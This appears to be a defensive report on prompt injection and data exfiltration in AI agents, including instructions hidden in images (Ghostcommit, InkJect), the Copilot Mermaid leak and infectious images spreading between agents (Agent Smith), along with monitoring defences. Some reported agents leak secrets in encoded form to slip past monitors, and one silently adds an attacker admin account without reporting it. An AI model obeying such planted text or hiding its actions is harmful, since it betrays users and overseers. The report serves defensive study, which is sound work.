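A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, let hidden text in a file leak a user's data through a diagram. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports that the security researcher Adam Logue prepared an Excel file with instructions in white text across several sheets. When a user asked Copilot to summarize the file, the instructions made it put the user's private data, such as recent emails, into a Mermaid diagram. The data was sent only if the user clicked on the diagram, as Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025) also notes. Logue reported the flaw on 15 August 2025, and by 26 September Microsoft had removed links from the diagrams to fix it.

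Mermaid is only one route for leaking data. In June, Willison (2025), a developer who follows such attacks closely, wrote about EchoLeak, an earlier flaw in the same Microsoft assistant, and said a dozen products had already leaked data through web addresses in a model's output. Willison argues that this kind of theft needs private data, exposure to malicious content and a way to send data out. If an agent has to read both outside files and the company's own records, the way to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove.

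### Rendering offline and restricting addresses

Drawing a diagram of this kind sends the data, so a monitor that renders the file on an ordinary connected machine causes the leak it was supposed to prevent. The monitor should instead render the file in an isolated environment without network access and record every request the file tries to make. A chart of regional totals doesn't need to make network requests, so a single attempt is enough reason to hold it.

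Offline rendering alone would have missed the Copilot leak, because nothing happened until the user clicked. The monitor also needs to list every address in the file. That list can miss an address that a script assembles only when it runs, so the two checks work best together. Neither check protects a recipient who opens an unchanged file on a connected computer, so the overseer also has to remove the addresses before the file goes out or control the program used to view it.

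The main drawback of cutting off the network is that legitimate content stops loading. An interactive map loses its background, and a chart that relies on an outside code library may not draw at all. The agent can often avoid the second problem by including the library in the file, which makes the file larger. Lee and colleagues report a similar trade-off in one of the eight agents, which blocks its own commands from making any network connection, even a legitimate one. They suggest a list of permitted addresses as a finer control.

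A list of approved addresses is less strict than it looks if it approves whole domains. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes a 2026 vulnerability, since patched, in which the malicious links pointed to genuine Microsoft domains. A filter that trusted Microsoft would have been less likely to flag them. Approving only complete addresses is safer because the agent can't add data to the end. The agent can still convey log₂(16) = 4 bits per picture by choosing among 16 approved logos. Storing the pictures in the file removes the need to request them from a server, but anyone who receives the file can still see which logo the agent chose.

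The list also has to cover every component that can reach the network. Another agent in Lee and colleagues' study had a web-fetching tool that required no approval, so an attacker could have sent the same data through it without drawing a diagram. Some vendors said that issues the researchers had reported were intended behaviour and did not plan to fix them. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that an agent's default settings restrict outside addresses.

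### Rebuilding the file from permitted parts

*Content disarm and reconstruction* (CDR) is an alternative to inspection that copies only permitted kinds of content from a file into a new one. It leaves out everything else, including material that no detector would have recognised. Companies mostly use CDR to keep malicious code out of incoming email and downloads, but an overseer can also use it on files that agents send out.

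Images are the simplest case. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) presents ImSan, a tool for *polyglots*, which are files that are valid in two formats at once, such as a picture that is also a program. ImSan loads the picture with a standard image library and saves it as a new file, which removes anything before or after the picture data or in its comment areas. The tool should run in isolation because a malicious picture could exploit a flaw in the image library to take control of it. A message in a PNG's lowest bits can survive re-saving, and removing it takes a sanitizer that works on the pixels themselves. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (Frants and Agaian, 2025) compares this kind of sanitizer with content disarm and reconstruction (CDR).

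For a report with charts, the overseer can choose how much to keep:

| Form in which the report goes out | What the rebuild removes | What the recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| New deck without notes, embedded workbooks or outside addresses | The customer table behind a chart, remote images | The ability to edit a chart through its data |
| PDF exported from that deck | Hidden slides and animations as well | Editing and animation |
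| PDF made only of page pictures | The original text layer as well | Search, copying, links and screen-reader access |
| CSV file, a plain-text table, in place of a spreadsheet | Other sheets, formulas and formatting | Calculations, charts and layout |

An exported PDF can still contain white text from the slides in its text layer, so it is still useful to compare that layer with the rendered page. A CSV file usually includes columns that were hidden in the spreadsheet, but as ordinary text that data loss prevention (DLP) software can read.

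Published evaluations of content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) report good results against malicious code but give an overseer very little evidence about leaks. OPSWAT (2026), which sells a CDR product, announced that the testing lab AV-Comparatives had recorded a 100 per cent sanitization rate for it on more than 300 test cases in roughly 50 file formats. Sasa Software's *New Study From CISA CDR Reduces Risk Content In Files By 98*, also a vendor's account, describes a pilot by the US cybersecurity agency CISA in which three CDR products used in series removed over 98 per cent of risky content. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of Microsoft Office OLE files* (2024) reports that its tool disarmed most threats in older Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and left the files functional.

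All these results concern content that could attack the recipient's computer. The PSNI's worksheet was an ordinary spreadsheet table with no code, so a CDR tool configured to stop malware might well have copied it into the new file. An overseer could test how a product handles leaks by putting marked records in speaker notes, hidden sheets, pivot tables and earlier versions of a PDF.

The damage that rebuilding does to legitimate files has also received little study. *Sanitized Source* (2026), which deals with the project files of industrial controllers, notes that there is little academic research on CDR in general. A small change to one of these project files can alter how a machine behaves. A sales report is far less delicate, but a spreadsheet whose formulas set order quantities has a similar problem. If the tool replaces the formulas with fixed values, the file will look right at first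 but give wrong quantities once someone updates the sales figures.

After its breach, the PSNI tried a simple form of rebuilding by ordering staff to answer all information requests in PDF, and later allowed CSV as well. The ICO accepted that this improved security but still found it inadequate. Freedom of information law requires the force to supply a spreadsheet, where reasonably practicable, if the requester prefers one, and the force had not added the new rule to the procedure its staff followed. The ICO suggested sending spreadsheets only on request, with checks for hidden data by the official handling the case and then by a team leader.

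## Ghostcommit and InkJect, two cases of instructions in images

Comparing a PDF's text layer with its page doesn't help when the instruction is part of a picture. Two demonstrations published in July 2026 show how an instruction in an image can reach a coding agent. In Ghostcommit, automated reviewers approved a change to a project without opening the image that came with it. In InkJect, scanning software examined the image but could not read the text that the agent's model could read.

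### An image the reviewers never opened

Developers keep a project's files in a shared store called a repository. Someone who wants to change the files sends a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it, often with help from AI review tools. Coding agents read the repository, including files such as AGENTS.md that give them standing instructions about the project.

The ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City published Ghostcommit on 11 July, according to Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026). The attack steals the contents of a .env file, where projects commonly keep passwords and API keys. Cyber Security News reports that two AI review tools, Cursor's Bugbot and CodeRabbit, flagged a plain-text version of the attack as high severity before anyone merged it.

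The researchers then split the instruction between two files. An entry in AGENTS.md that looked like a harmless coding convention referred the agent to a PNG image that held the rest. Bleeping Computer's *'Ghostcommit' hides prompt injection in images to fool AI agents, steal secrets* explains that this version got past both tools because they never open image files. A human reviewer might well skip the image too.

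Merging the change did no harm until a developer later asked a coding agent for something unrelated. The agent read the image, opened the .env file and wrote its full contents into the new code as a list of whole numbers, which looked like an ordinary constant. Anyone who could read the code and knew what the numbers stood for could recover the secrets. By then, the pull request that caused the theft had passed review, and the change containing the secrets came from a trusted developer.

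Whether the attack worked depended more on the *harness* than on the model. A harness is the program around a model that controls which files the model loads, which tools it has and what safeguards apply. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets when it ran in Cursor and Antigravity, but refused in Anthropic's own Claude Code, saying it was inappropriate to exfiltrate them. In Claude Code, every model the group tested refused.

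This is good evidence that the harness matters, because the model was the same in all three tools. It doesn't show that Claude Code is immune to hidden instructions. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) records a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN researchers in which hidden prompts in clean-looking repositories led Claude Code to run malicious commands. The AI Now Institute reports another exploit that works on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, when they are used to check third-party code for security problems. That exploit put its instructions in source code rather than an image, so it is weak evidence of how either tool would handle Ghostcommit.

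### Text that the scanner could not read

InkJect is a visual prompt injection vulnerability found by DeepKeep, which sells security for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the problem. The attacker places an image with barely visible text in a public repository. When a user asks a model to build something using that repository as a reference, the model processes the image as part of its normal work. Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, reports that InkJect affected GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5.

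In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The model also added a member login system with an administrator account for the attacker, and gave no sign that it had done anything beyond the request.

DeepKeep found that faint text got past security scanning and distorted lettering defeated OCR, but the models could still read both. Yossi Altevet, the company's technology chief, says the models would flag and refuse the same kind of attack in text form. DeepKeep disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic, but Davison reports no reply from either. InkJect shows that the attack is possible, but Davison gives no success rates beyond saying that they varied between models.

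OCR's failure is plausible because current vision-language models read the image directly. Earlier systems often converted an image to text first, and attackers targeted that step, as NVIDIA explains in its research on multimodal attacks. An OCR scanner placed in front of a current model has different weaknesses from the model, so it may miss text that the model will read.

The two cases need different fixes. Sending the image to any capable vision-language model would have given Ghostcommit's reviewers a chance to catch the instruction. In InkJect, the scanner already had the image, so the overseer needs a scanner that is better at reading images. In the sales report example, a monitor that checks the slides' text but skips the logo would miss an instruction in the logo, as in Ghostcommit. A monitor that runs OCR on the logo could still miss it, as in InkJect.

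### How often models obey text in an image

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements for commercial models. The study paired each of 100 document images with an ordinary user question and added one line of text to each image. In one test, the attack succeeded if the model called a particular tool with exactly the right arguments, although the system prompt allowed the tool only when the user's request required it. In the other, it succeeded if the model revealed an item of invented personal data that the system prompt told it to protect.

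They compared plain instructions with wording that another AI model had refined. The refining model used the target's responses as feedback and could make up to 1,600 attempts per image. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the attack succeeded.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call, plain instruction | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Tool call, refined wording | 47 | 47 | 85 |
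| Same, in 8-pixel type | 7 | 5 | 76 |
| Same, at the lowest contrast | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| Private data, plain instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private data, refined wording | 90 | 99 | 99 |

The gap between plain and refined wording is much larger than the margin of error, which is about 10 points either way for a rate of 47 per cent on 100 tasks. Models usually treat a plain instruction in a document as part of the document, so a test that uses only plain instructions will make them look safer than they are against an attacker who can keep trying. The median successful attack on Claude took 17 rounds of up to 32 attempts each, or at most 544 queries, which a program can easily send.

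Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) point out in *Reading Between the Pixels* that text in images varies in size and visibility in practice. Their results for small and faint type bear directly on InkJect. At the lowest contrast, where the background of the injected line nearly matched the page, the attack never worked on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, but it worked on Gemini almost as well as clear text did. DeepKeep tested other models on a different kind of task, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that barely visible text is a serious threat to some models and a weak one to others.

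An attacker may be unable to query the target or may not know what the user will ask. Chen and colleagues therefore tried lines refined against Claude on the other two models, where they succeeded in 20 per cent of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39 per cent on Gemini. When they reused a line on the same model with a different image and question, the rates were 30 and 56 per cent. Even a 20 per cent rate is high if the attacker can send several images. With five independent attempts at that rate, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent of the time, though attempts on the same model are unlikely to be fully independent.

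Adding an image can also strengthen an attack that often fails as text alone. Chen and colleagues simulated the open-source agent OpenClaw connected to a public channel on the chat service Discord. The agent's system prompt forbids it to follow instructions in outside data, and warnings surround each untrusted message. The attacker tried to overwrite a file that the agent loads as trusted instructions every time it starts. Text alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32 per cent of cases against Gemini. Text with an image succeeded in 90 per cent of cases against GPT-5.5 and 100 per cent against Gemini. The researchers then used one image and one message on a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

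The attack may succeed less often than these rates against agents that fetch files themselves. The tests put the image in the user's message. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to work less well when the image comes from a tool call, because models are trained to give tool results less authority, but they did not test this. The coding agents in Ghostcommit and InkJect opened images from a repository, which is closer to the untested case. All three models are also older than the best ones of late 2026.

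### When a changed answer becomes an action

Liu and Lao (2026) object in *VisInject* that papers on one family of image attacks commonly report success rates of 60 to 80 per cent, but combine cases where the image merely changes the model's answer with cases where the attacker's chosen content appears in the answer. The latter cases matter most to a monitor's owner, along with whether any action follows.

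*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an attack survives at each stage. It tested five small open models in agents that operate a computer from screenshots. Each agent had a harmless task that involved visiting a web page with a picture on it. The picture's pixel pattern had been trained to make the model produce a command, such as one to copy a private key or delete a folder, but the picture contained no readable instruction.

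Across 600 cases, the model produced the target text in 84.5 per cent, the agent's software recognised it as the intended action in 47.0 per cent, and files or services on the computer changed in 20.3 per cent. The last figure varied widely between agents. It was 55.8 per cent with Qwen3.5-4B and zero with UI-TARS-1.5-7B. UI-TARS produced the target text every time, so measuring only the text would have ranked it as the most vulnerable of the five agents.

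Liu and colleagues trained each picture on the same model they attacked, which gave the attacker a great advantage. The attack also depended on position on the page. In one check, it produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at the trained position and in none of 96 attempts at eight others. Chen and colleagues found that pixel patterns trained on open models hardly worked on commercial ones, with a success rate of zero for two methods and at most 10 per cent for a third. For an overseer who uses commercial models, legible text is currently a more urgent problem than pixel patterns.

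### Showing the reviewer what the agent will see

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a similar gap in ordinary text on GitHub, a site that hosts repositories. GitHub displays issues and comments as formatted pages, which may leave out some of the underlying text. Most agents receive the unformatted source, so they can read text that the maintainer doesn't see. For both images and text, the remedy is for the reviewer and the downstream agent to see the same content.

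Sending both of them the same file is not quite enough. The security company Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) that an image can look harmless at full size but reveal an instruction when a system shrinks it for the model. The company stole user data this way from systems including Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Neither a person who opens the original image nor a monitor with a higher size limit than the agent's model would see the instruction.

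The simplest solution is to shrink the image once, check the result, and give the downstream agent only that version. The smaller version has to be small enough that the agent's model won't shrink it again. The agent should also have no access to the original, because an agent with a code interpreter could crop or enlarge it. Shrinking may make small print illegible, in which case the overseer can split a large page into several images and check each one.

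A reviewing model that is the same as the downstream agent's model has the best chance of reading whatever the agent can read, but the same injected line may also work on it and get the image approved. A different model may resist that line. Only 43 per cent of the lines that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 also worked on GPT-5.5. But a different model may also miss text that the agent can read. Claude and GPT-5.5 never obeyed the faintest text. If they could not read it, they would be poor reviewers for an agent that runs on Gemini. An overseer who can run two reviewers could use the agent's model and a different one, and hold any image that either flags.

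The reviewer should have no tools, so that an injected instruction can at worst make it approve a bad image. It should also receive the image itself, not a written description. Legitimate images often contain instructions, such as a screenshot of a tutorial or a slide that asks staff to submit figures by Friday, so the reviewer needs to know the agent's task to judge whether text belongs in the image.

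### Defences inside the agent

An overseer might prefer to let all images through and make the agent resist any instructions in them. Chen and colleagues tried seven simple defences of this kind against the tool-call attack. The percentages again show how often the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Prompt to treat image text as data | 11 | 36 | 14 |
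| Prompt to call tools only for the user | 8 | 46 | 18 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 24 | 21 | 65 |
| Halving the resolution and enlarging again | 25 | 4 | 57 |
| OCR text with suspected injections removed | 19 | 38 | 46 |
| Same, with a warning to the model | 3 | 32 | 16 |
| Full OCR text, marked as untrusted | 6 | 21 | 5 |

No defence brought the rate close to zero for all three models. Some that worked well for one model did almost nothing for another. The prompt telling models to call tools only for the user cut Claude's rate from 47 to 8 per cent but left GPT-5.5's at 46 per cent. An overseer therefore has to test a defence on the model it will protect, and again after changing models.

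In the OCR tests, the model received the extracted text along with the image, so it could still see the injected line in the image even when the filter had removed it from the text. The figures therefore don't show how well the filter would work as a monitor that blocks the image altogether. They also favour the defences, because the researchers refined each line against an undefended model and did not let the attack adapt. An attacker who knew about a defence would probably do better.

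### Following references between files

Each half of the Ghostcommit instruction looked harmless to a reviewer that read only text. A monitor can open every file that AGENTS.md mentions, and any files that those mention in turn. It should then give the reviewer the whole set at once, so that the reviewer can judge the two halves together. A stricter rule would ban references to images in instruction files. Few projects would lose much, since they can write their coding conventions as text.

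Relying on people to notice a suspicious entry is less promising. *Agent READMEs* examined 2,303 instruction files of this type from 1,925 repositories and found that they are complex, hard to read and often extended with small additions, so one more line would not attract attention. NVIDIA recommends protecting the integrity of AGENTS.md files and monitoring files for unexpected changes. That should also help against the OpenClaw attack, which overwrote trusted files, but it would not stop a maintainer from approving a malicious entry in a pull request, as in Ghostcommit.

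Tracing references can miss images that the agent finds by itself. In InkJect, the user pointed the model to a repository and the model found the image there. In such cases, the monitor has to check each image when the agent opens it, wherever it comes from.

### Checking later work and limiting access

An image can affect an agent's behaviour long after the agent has read it. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* presents altered images that leave a model's behaviour normal at first and trigger a harmful response several turns later. A monitor that checks only the agent's next reply would miss that response, so it needs to check everything the agent produces for the rest of the session. Ghostcommit requires monitoring later sessions too, because the image stays in the repository and any of them may open it.

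Searching the new code for known passwords would not have caught Ghostcommit, because the secrets appeared as numbers. For example, if each character is replaced by its standard numeric code, "key" becomes 107, 101, 121. A monitor can convert lists of numbers back into text and search again, but an attacker can choose a less common encoding. A monitor can also check the length of these lists. With standard codes, a .env file of 1,000 characters becomes 1,000 numbers, which should look odd in a small change.

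A record of the files the agent opened is more reliable than either clue. An agent rarely needs to read .env for an unrelated job, and Malwarebytes advises monitoring agents for unusual attempts to read credentials. The record would not help with InkJect's login system, which involved no stolen secret. In that case, the monitor has to compare the finished code with the request and check whether an information page needs administrator accounts. It should make this comparison even when the agent has completed its task, because in some of Liu and colleagues' successful attacks the agent ran the malicious command and then returned to the user's job.

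Limiting an agent's access to secrets works even when every check on the image has failed. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that run automatically in GitHub projects, describes a workflow in which a routine step saved an access token where the reviewing agent could read it. Text in a pull request could get the agent to disclose the token. Changing one setting stopped the workflow from saving the token, so the attack could no longer steal it. The overseer of a coding agent can similarly replace the real .env file with dummy values and keep the real keys on a server that the agent cannot reach.

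This is easy when the agent only writes code, but harder when it also has to test that code against live services, though short-lived keys with narrow permissions reduce the damage. For agents that outsiders can trigger through public issues, *GitInject* also suggests letting only a project's members and owners start them. Neither measure would have prevented InkJect, because an agent can add a login system without access to any secrets. It only needs permission to write code, which a coding agent always has, so the overseer still has to review the code before it goes live.

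## Agent Smith, an image that spreads between agents

An image can spread between agents that save pictures and show them to each other, whereas Ghostcommit's image stayed in one repository until an agent opened it. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated this spread with up to one million agents. One altered picture, placed in the memory of a single agent or a small share of agents, spread until nearly every agent was producing harmful text. The agents ran on a model that is now very old, but the study's equation for the spread is still a good way to judge a defence.

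### The memory and retrieval loop

Each simulated agent has a vision-language model (LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023), a text history of its last three exchanges and an album of its last ten images. A retrieval module picks images from the album. The agents share the same model but have different names, personalities and starting pictures. In every round, the simulation splits them at random into questioners and answerers, pairs them up, and runs each pair through four steps:

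1. The questioner writes a short plan based on its text history.
2. Its retrieval module picks the picture in its album that best matches the plan.
3. The questioner writes a question about the picture and sends both to the answerer.
4. The answerer replies. Both agents save the exchange, and the answerer also saves the picture, dropping its oldest one if the album is full.

The altered image exploits steps 2 and 4. The retrieval module picks it almost regardless of the plan, and a model that sees it tends to produce a sentence chosen by the attacker. An infected questioner therefore sends the image to its partner, which saves it and sends it on when its turn comes to ask. The attacker does nothing after placing the first image. People are unlikely to notice the changes, because they are either slight shifts in pixel values or confined to a thin border.

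### How fast the image spread

In the main tests, Gu and colleagues started with one carrier among 256 agents and counted an output as harmful only if it matched the attacker's sentence exactly. When the agents' conversations were fairly varied, 81 to 87 per cent of the agents produced the sentence in round 16, and about 98 per cent did in round 24. An attacker who compromised one new agent per round would have reached only 32 agents after 32 rounds. Instructions in plain text, or written visibly on a picture, infected no agents.

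To save computing time, Gu and colleagues started the million-agent run with the image in 1,024 albums, about one in a thousand, instead of just one. Nearly all agents were infected before round 32. Starting from a single agent would have delayed this but probably not prevented it. Half of the infected agents ask questions in any round, so early on the number infected can grow by half each round. At that rate, going from 1 agent to 1,024 takes about 17 rounds.

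Some weaker versions of the image still spread quickly from album to album, but the agents carrying them often did not produce the harmful sentence, or produced something similar that the exact-match rule didn't count. A monitor that looked only for the sentence would have missed most of these carriers.

### The spread model and its threshold

Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. The infection rate β is the probability that a questioner with the image passes it to an answerer without it, and the recovery rate γ is the probability that a carrier loses it in a given round. For a large population, the share in the next round is:

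c(next) = c − γc + ½βc(1 − c)

The second term is the carriers that recover, and the third is the new infections. There is one chat for every two agents, and c(1 − c) is the chance that the questioner has the image and the answerer doesn't.

Gu and colleagues show that when β > 2γ, the infected share c settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few agents were infected at first. When β ≤ 2γ, the infection dies out. The ratio β/(2γ) is the number of agents that one carrier infects before it recovers, when almost all the other agents are clean. Epidemiologists call this the *reproduction number*, and an outbreak needs it to be above 1.

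Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.1 and 1 per cent of agents carry the image. The infection grows because β is above the threshold of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. It reaches about 12 per cent of agents after ten rounds and 59 per cent after twenty, and levels off at 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75 per cent.

If a defence halves β to 0.4 and raises γ to 0.25, the threshold becomes 0.5 and the infection shrinks by about 5 per cent per round, from 1 per cent of agents to 0.6 per cent after ten rounds. Both changes are necessary. If the defence halved β but left γ at 0.1, the infection would still settle at half of all agents.

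β is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. In this model, a defence that clears at least half of the carriers in every round therefore meets the condition against any image.

The model is less reliable near the threshold. An agent receives a picture every second round on average, so a picture stays in an album of ten for about 20 rounds (γ ≈ 0.05) and in an album of two for about four (γ ≈ 0.25). With the smaller album, the formula predicts that at most 50 per cent of agents will carry the image, even if β is 1. When Gu and colleagues tried albums of two, the infection slowed, with 44 to 56 per cent of agents infected in round 16, but it still reached 90 per cent by about round 24. This is probably because carriers keep receiving fresh copies, so they lose the image less often than the estimate assumes. An overseer should therefore aim well below the threshold.

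### Differences from real agents

Real agents rarely talk to random partners, store every picture they receive or retrieve pictures to make conversation. The attacker in the simulation also had full access to one agent, including the model and retrieval module that all the others used. This access seems to matter a great deal, since Chen and colleagues found that pixel patterns made for open models hardly worked on commercial ones.

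Using several models gives only partial protection. When half of the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on another open model, InstructBLIP, an image made for both still infected nearly all of them. Random resizing, flipping and JPEG compression didn't stop the spread either, but the attacker had prepared for these changes and altered the image more strongly. Sanitizers that rework the pixels more thoroughly are a separate defence.

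The best evidence on current models comes from text rather than images. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that had private memories and could not contact each other. Their users exchanged documents, and an instruction planted in one document could enter an assistant's memory and reappear in files it wrote later. In populations of 30 assistants with three planted documents, the instruction reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90 to 100 per cent of those on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assistants infected early each went on to infect an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, which is above the threshold of one needed for the instruction to keep spreading.

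The number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, instead of exponentially. Assistants usually adopted the instruction once they read an infected file, but they didn't often come across one. Real networks may well slow an infectious image in the same way. The attack also depended on the assistants sending their files to an outside service, which strict limits on outgoing connections would prevent.

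### A cure that spreads

The first defence designed for Agent Smith spreads a second image. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the defender control of only 4 of 128 agents, which act as guards. A language model checks the guards' answers. When it finds a harmful one, the guard creates a harmless "cure" image that the retrieval module will rank above the infectious one. Other agents then retrieve the cure and pass it on the same way the infectious image spreads.

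The defence lowered peak infection from 99–100 per cent of agents to 55–78 per cent, and by round 50 at most about 3 per cent were still infected. The check on answers missed 3 per cent of harmful ones even with three attempts, but this had little effect because guards usually encounter the image several times.

Wu and colleagues derive their own condition for recovery, which is that the cure has to convert infected agents faster than the infectious image converts cured ones. The late fall in infections fits that condition. But Cowpox does nothing until a guard receives the image. At first, β and γ are therefore the same as without a defence, and the outbreak is well above Gu and colleagues' threshold. By round 32, 84 to 92 per cent of agents had been infected at least once. That may be tolerable if infected agents only produce an offensive sentence, but not if each one deletes files or sends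 customer data away.

Adding more guards lowered the peak, to about 40 per cent with 16 of them. Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who had obtained the cure and released a new image designed to beat it. This second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. But the cure crowds out other pictures, so agents keep returning to the same topics.

### Checking every album before each chat

In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) have each agent check itself before it talks to anyone. The agent simulates conversations with itself using several invented personalities. In a clean agent, different personalities lead to different pictures and replies. If the same picture keeps coming up and the replies are all alike, the agent is probably infected. It then deletes its newest picture or, for an older infection, repeatedly splits the album in half until it finds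 the infected picture.

Ma and colleagues compared this method with Cowpox on 128 agents, four of them infected at the start. The table gives the results for one version of the attack, as percentages of agents.

| Model | Peak, no defence | Peak, Cowpox | Ever infected, Cowpox | Ever infected, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 40.6 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 92.2 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
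| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.6 | 82.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The paper also reports infection figures for a fourth model, InstructBLIP, but they are identical to those for InternVL2, which looks like a copying error. With the self-check, at most 7 of 128 agents (5.47 per cent) became infected in any version of the attack on LLaVA-1.5.

In separate tests, this defence recognised at least 88 per cent of infected agents, and its cleaning step removed 97.7 per cent of infectious images. Together these give a recovery rate of about 0.88 × 0.977 ≈ 0.86 per round, well above the threshold of 0.5 that is enough for any image. Because the check relies on repetition, an attacker might still get past it with an image that comes up only occasionally, though such an image would also spread more slowly.

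The self-check has to run on nearly every agent. Suppose unprotected agents lose the image at a rate of 0.05 and β is 1. An unprotected carrier infects another unprotected agent with probability ½(1 − f) per round, where f is the protected share. The infection dies out among unprotected agents only if ½(1 − f) is at most 0.05, so at least 90 per cent of agents need the check. An overseer who controls only a few agents in a large network is better off with something like Cowpox.

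The rehearsals double the running time. They also wrongly flag 6 to 7 per cent of healthy agents, so if rounds are independent, a healthy agent would start deleting harmless pictures about once every 15 rounds. In infected albums, the cleaning kept 80.6 per cent of the harmless pictures.

### Guards that use the network or the content's origin

Other defences use the connections between agents. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied text attacks and distinguished agents that the attacker controls from ordinary agents that those agents have misled. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 11 percentage points higher for memory attacks, and 30 points higher for attacks through tools, when the guard dealt only with the controlled agents than when it dealt with both groups. INFA-Guard uses the pattern of connections to find both groups. It replaces the controlled agents with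 copies of a clean agent and corrects the replies of the misled ones.

With 50 agents and no defence, the share behaving wrongly rose from 13.3 to 17.3 per cent over three rounds. With the guard, it fell from 10.2 to 9.2 per cent. The share should fall when the spread is below the threshold, but three rounds are too few to be confident that it is, and with 20 agents the share was 9.0 per cent in the first round and 9.1 in the third. Zhou and colleagues do not report the infection and recovery rates that would show whether the spread is below the threshold.

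*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes T-Guard, which controls how much agents trust each other based on their place in the network. In preliminary tests, a prototype blocked 94.8 per cent of the spread. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) describes a system that cleans text and images before an agent reads them, and records the source and a trust score for each piece of text and each region of an image. It detected 94 per cent of injections, compared with 52 to 66 per cent for keyword filters, output filters and safety training. A measure of how much untrusted content influenced the output fell from 0.24 to 0.07.

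Neither study measured recovery. By a rough calculation, if either system stopped 94 per cent of transfers in Agent Smith's chats, β would fall from at most 1 to at most 0.06. That is below the threshold of about 0.1 for albums of ten, so the infection would die out.

The weak point in this calculation is that Agent Smith spreads copies of one image. A detector that misses the image once will probably miss every identical copy. A 94 per cent detection rate on a varied test set may therefore mean a 6 per cent chance that the detector misses every copy in an outbreak, rather than a 6 per cent chance that it misses any given copy. Running two different kinds of check, such as an image scanner and Ma and colleagues' test for repetition, would make it less likely that every copy is missed.

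### Where to inspect

The shape of the network largely determines where a check is most useful. In a star network, one central agent relays everything between the others. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes a case in which the detector flagged the clean central agent and missed the infected one at the edge. Cutting the central agent's outgoing links still stopped the spread, because the infection had no other route. In a random network, the same kind of mistake can let the infection spread along several paths.

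A shared forum is riskier still, because every post reaches every agent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculates that one compromised agent on such a forum can start an outbreak once there are more than ten agents, even if they all use the most resistant model it considers. That implies that a malicious post has only about a 10 per cent chance of compromising each reader. Making the model twice as resistant would help only until the forum doubled in size, so the monitor should check each post before it appears.

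Shared files can work in a similar way. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the most prolific 20 per cent of infected assistants caused 69 per cent of transmissions, and more than half infected nobody. An overseer who cannot inspect everything should start with the files and agents that the most other agents read from.

Agents that browse the web or open outside documents need checks too. Liang and colleagues point out that an agent with no outside access can still receive harmful content through several other agents. In the sales report example, the planning agent may never open a web page, but it is exposed if the reporting agent takes a picture from one. Checks where outside content enters and at the central points work well together. Chats between random pairs have no central point, so the check has to run on nearly every agent.

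### Checking images again when they come out of memory

An infectious picture can stay in an album or shared image library long after it arrives. Suppose the company's agents keep logos and old charts in a shared library, and one logo is infectious. A scan on arrival might miss it because the detector is out of date, or because another program wrote the file directly to the library. If agents treat everything in the library as safe, they will keep reading the logo even after the detector has improved.

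An image's effect also depends on the conversation. In Gu and colleagues' study, some agents carrying the image produced no harmful text for a time, possibly because new exchanges had changed the context. A scan that tests an image with one neutral question could therefore miss a harmful one. When an agent retrieves an image, the monitor should test it again with the agent's current task before the agent's model processes it.

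The library's records of which pictures it returned can help detect an attack. If a library of ten pictures were equally likely to return any of them, five unrelated requests would all return the same one once in 10,000 times. A real library will return some pictures, such as the company logo, more often than others, so a picture that comes up unusually often is a reason for a closer look but not proof of an attack.

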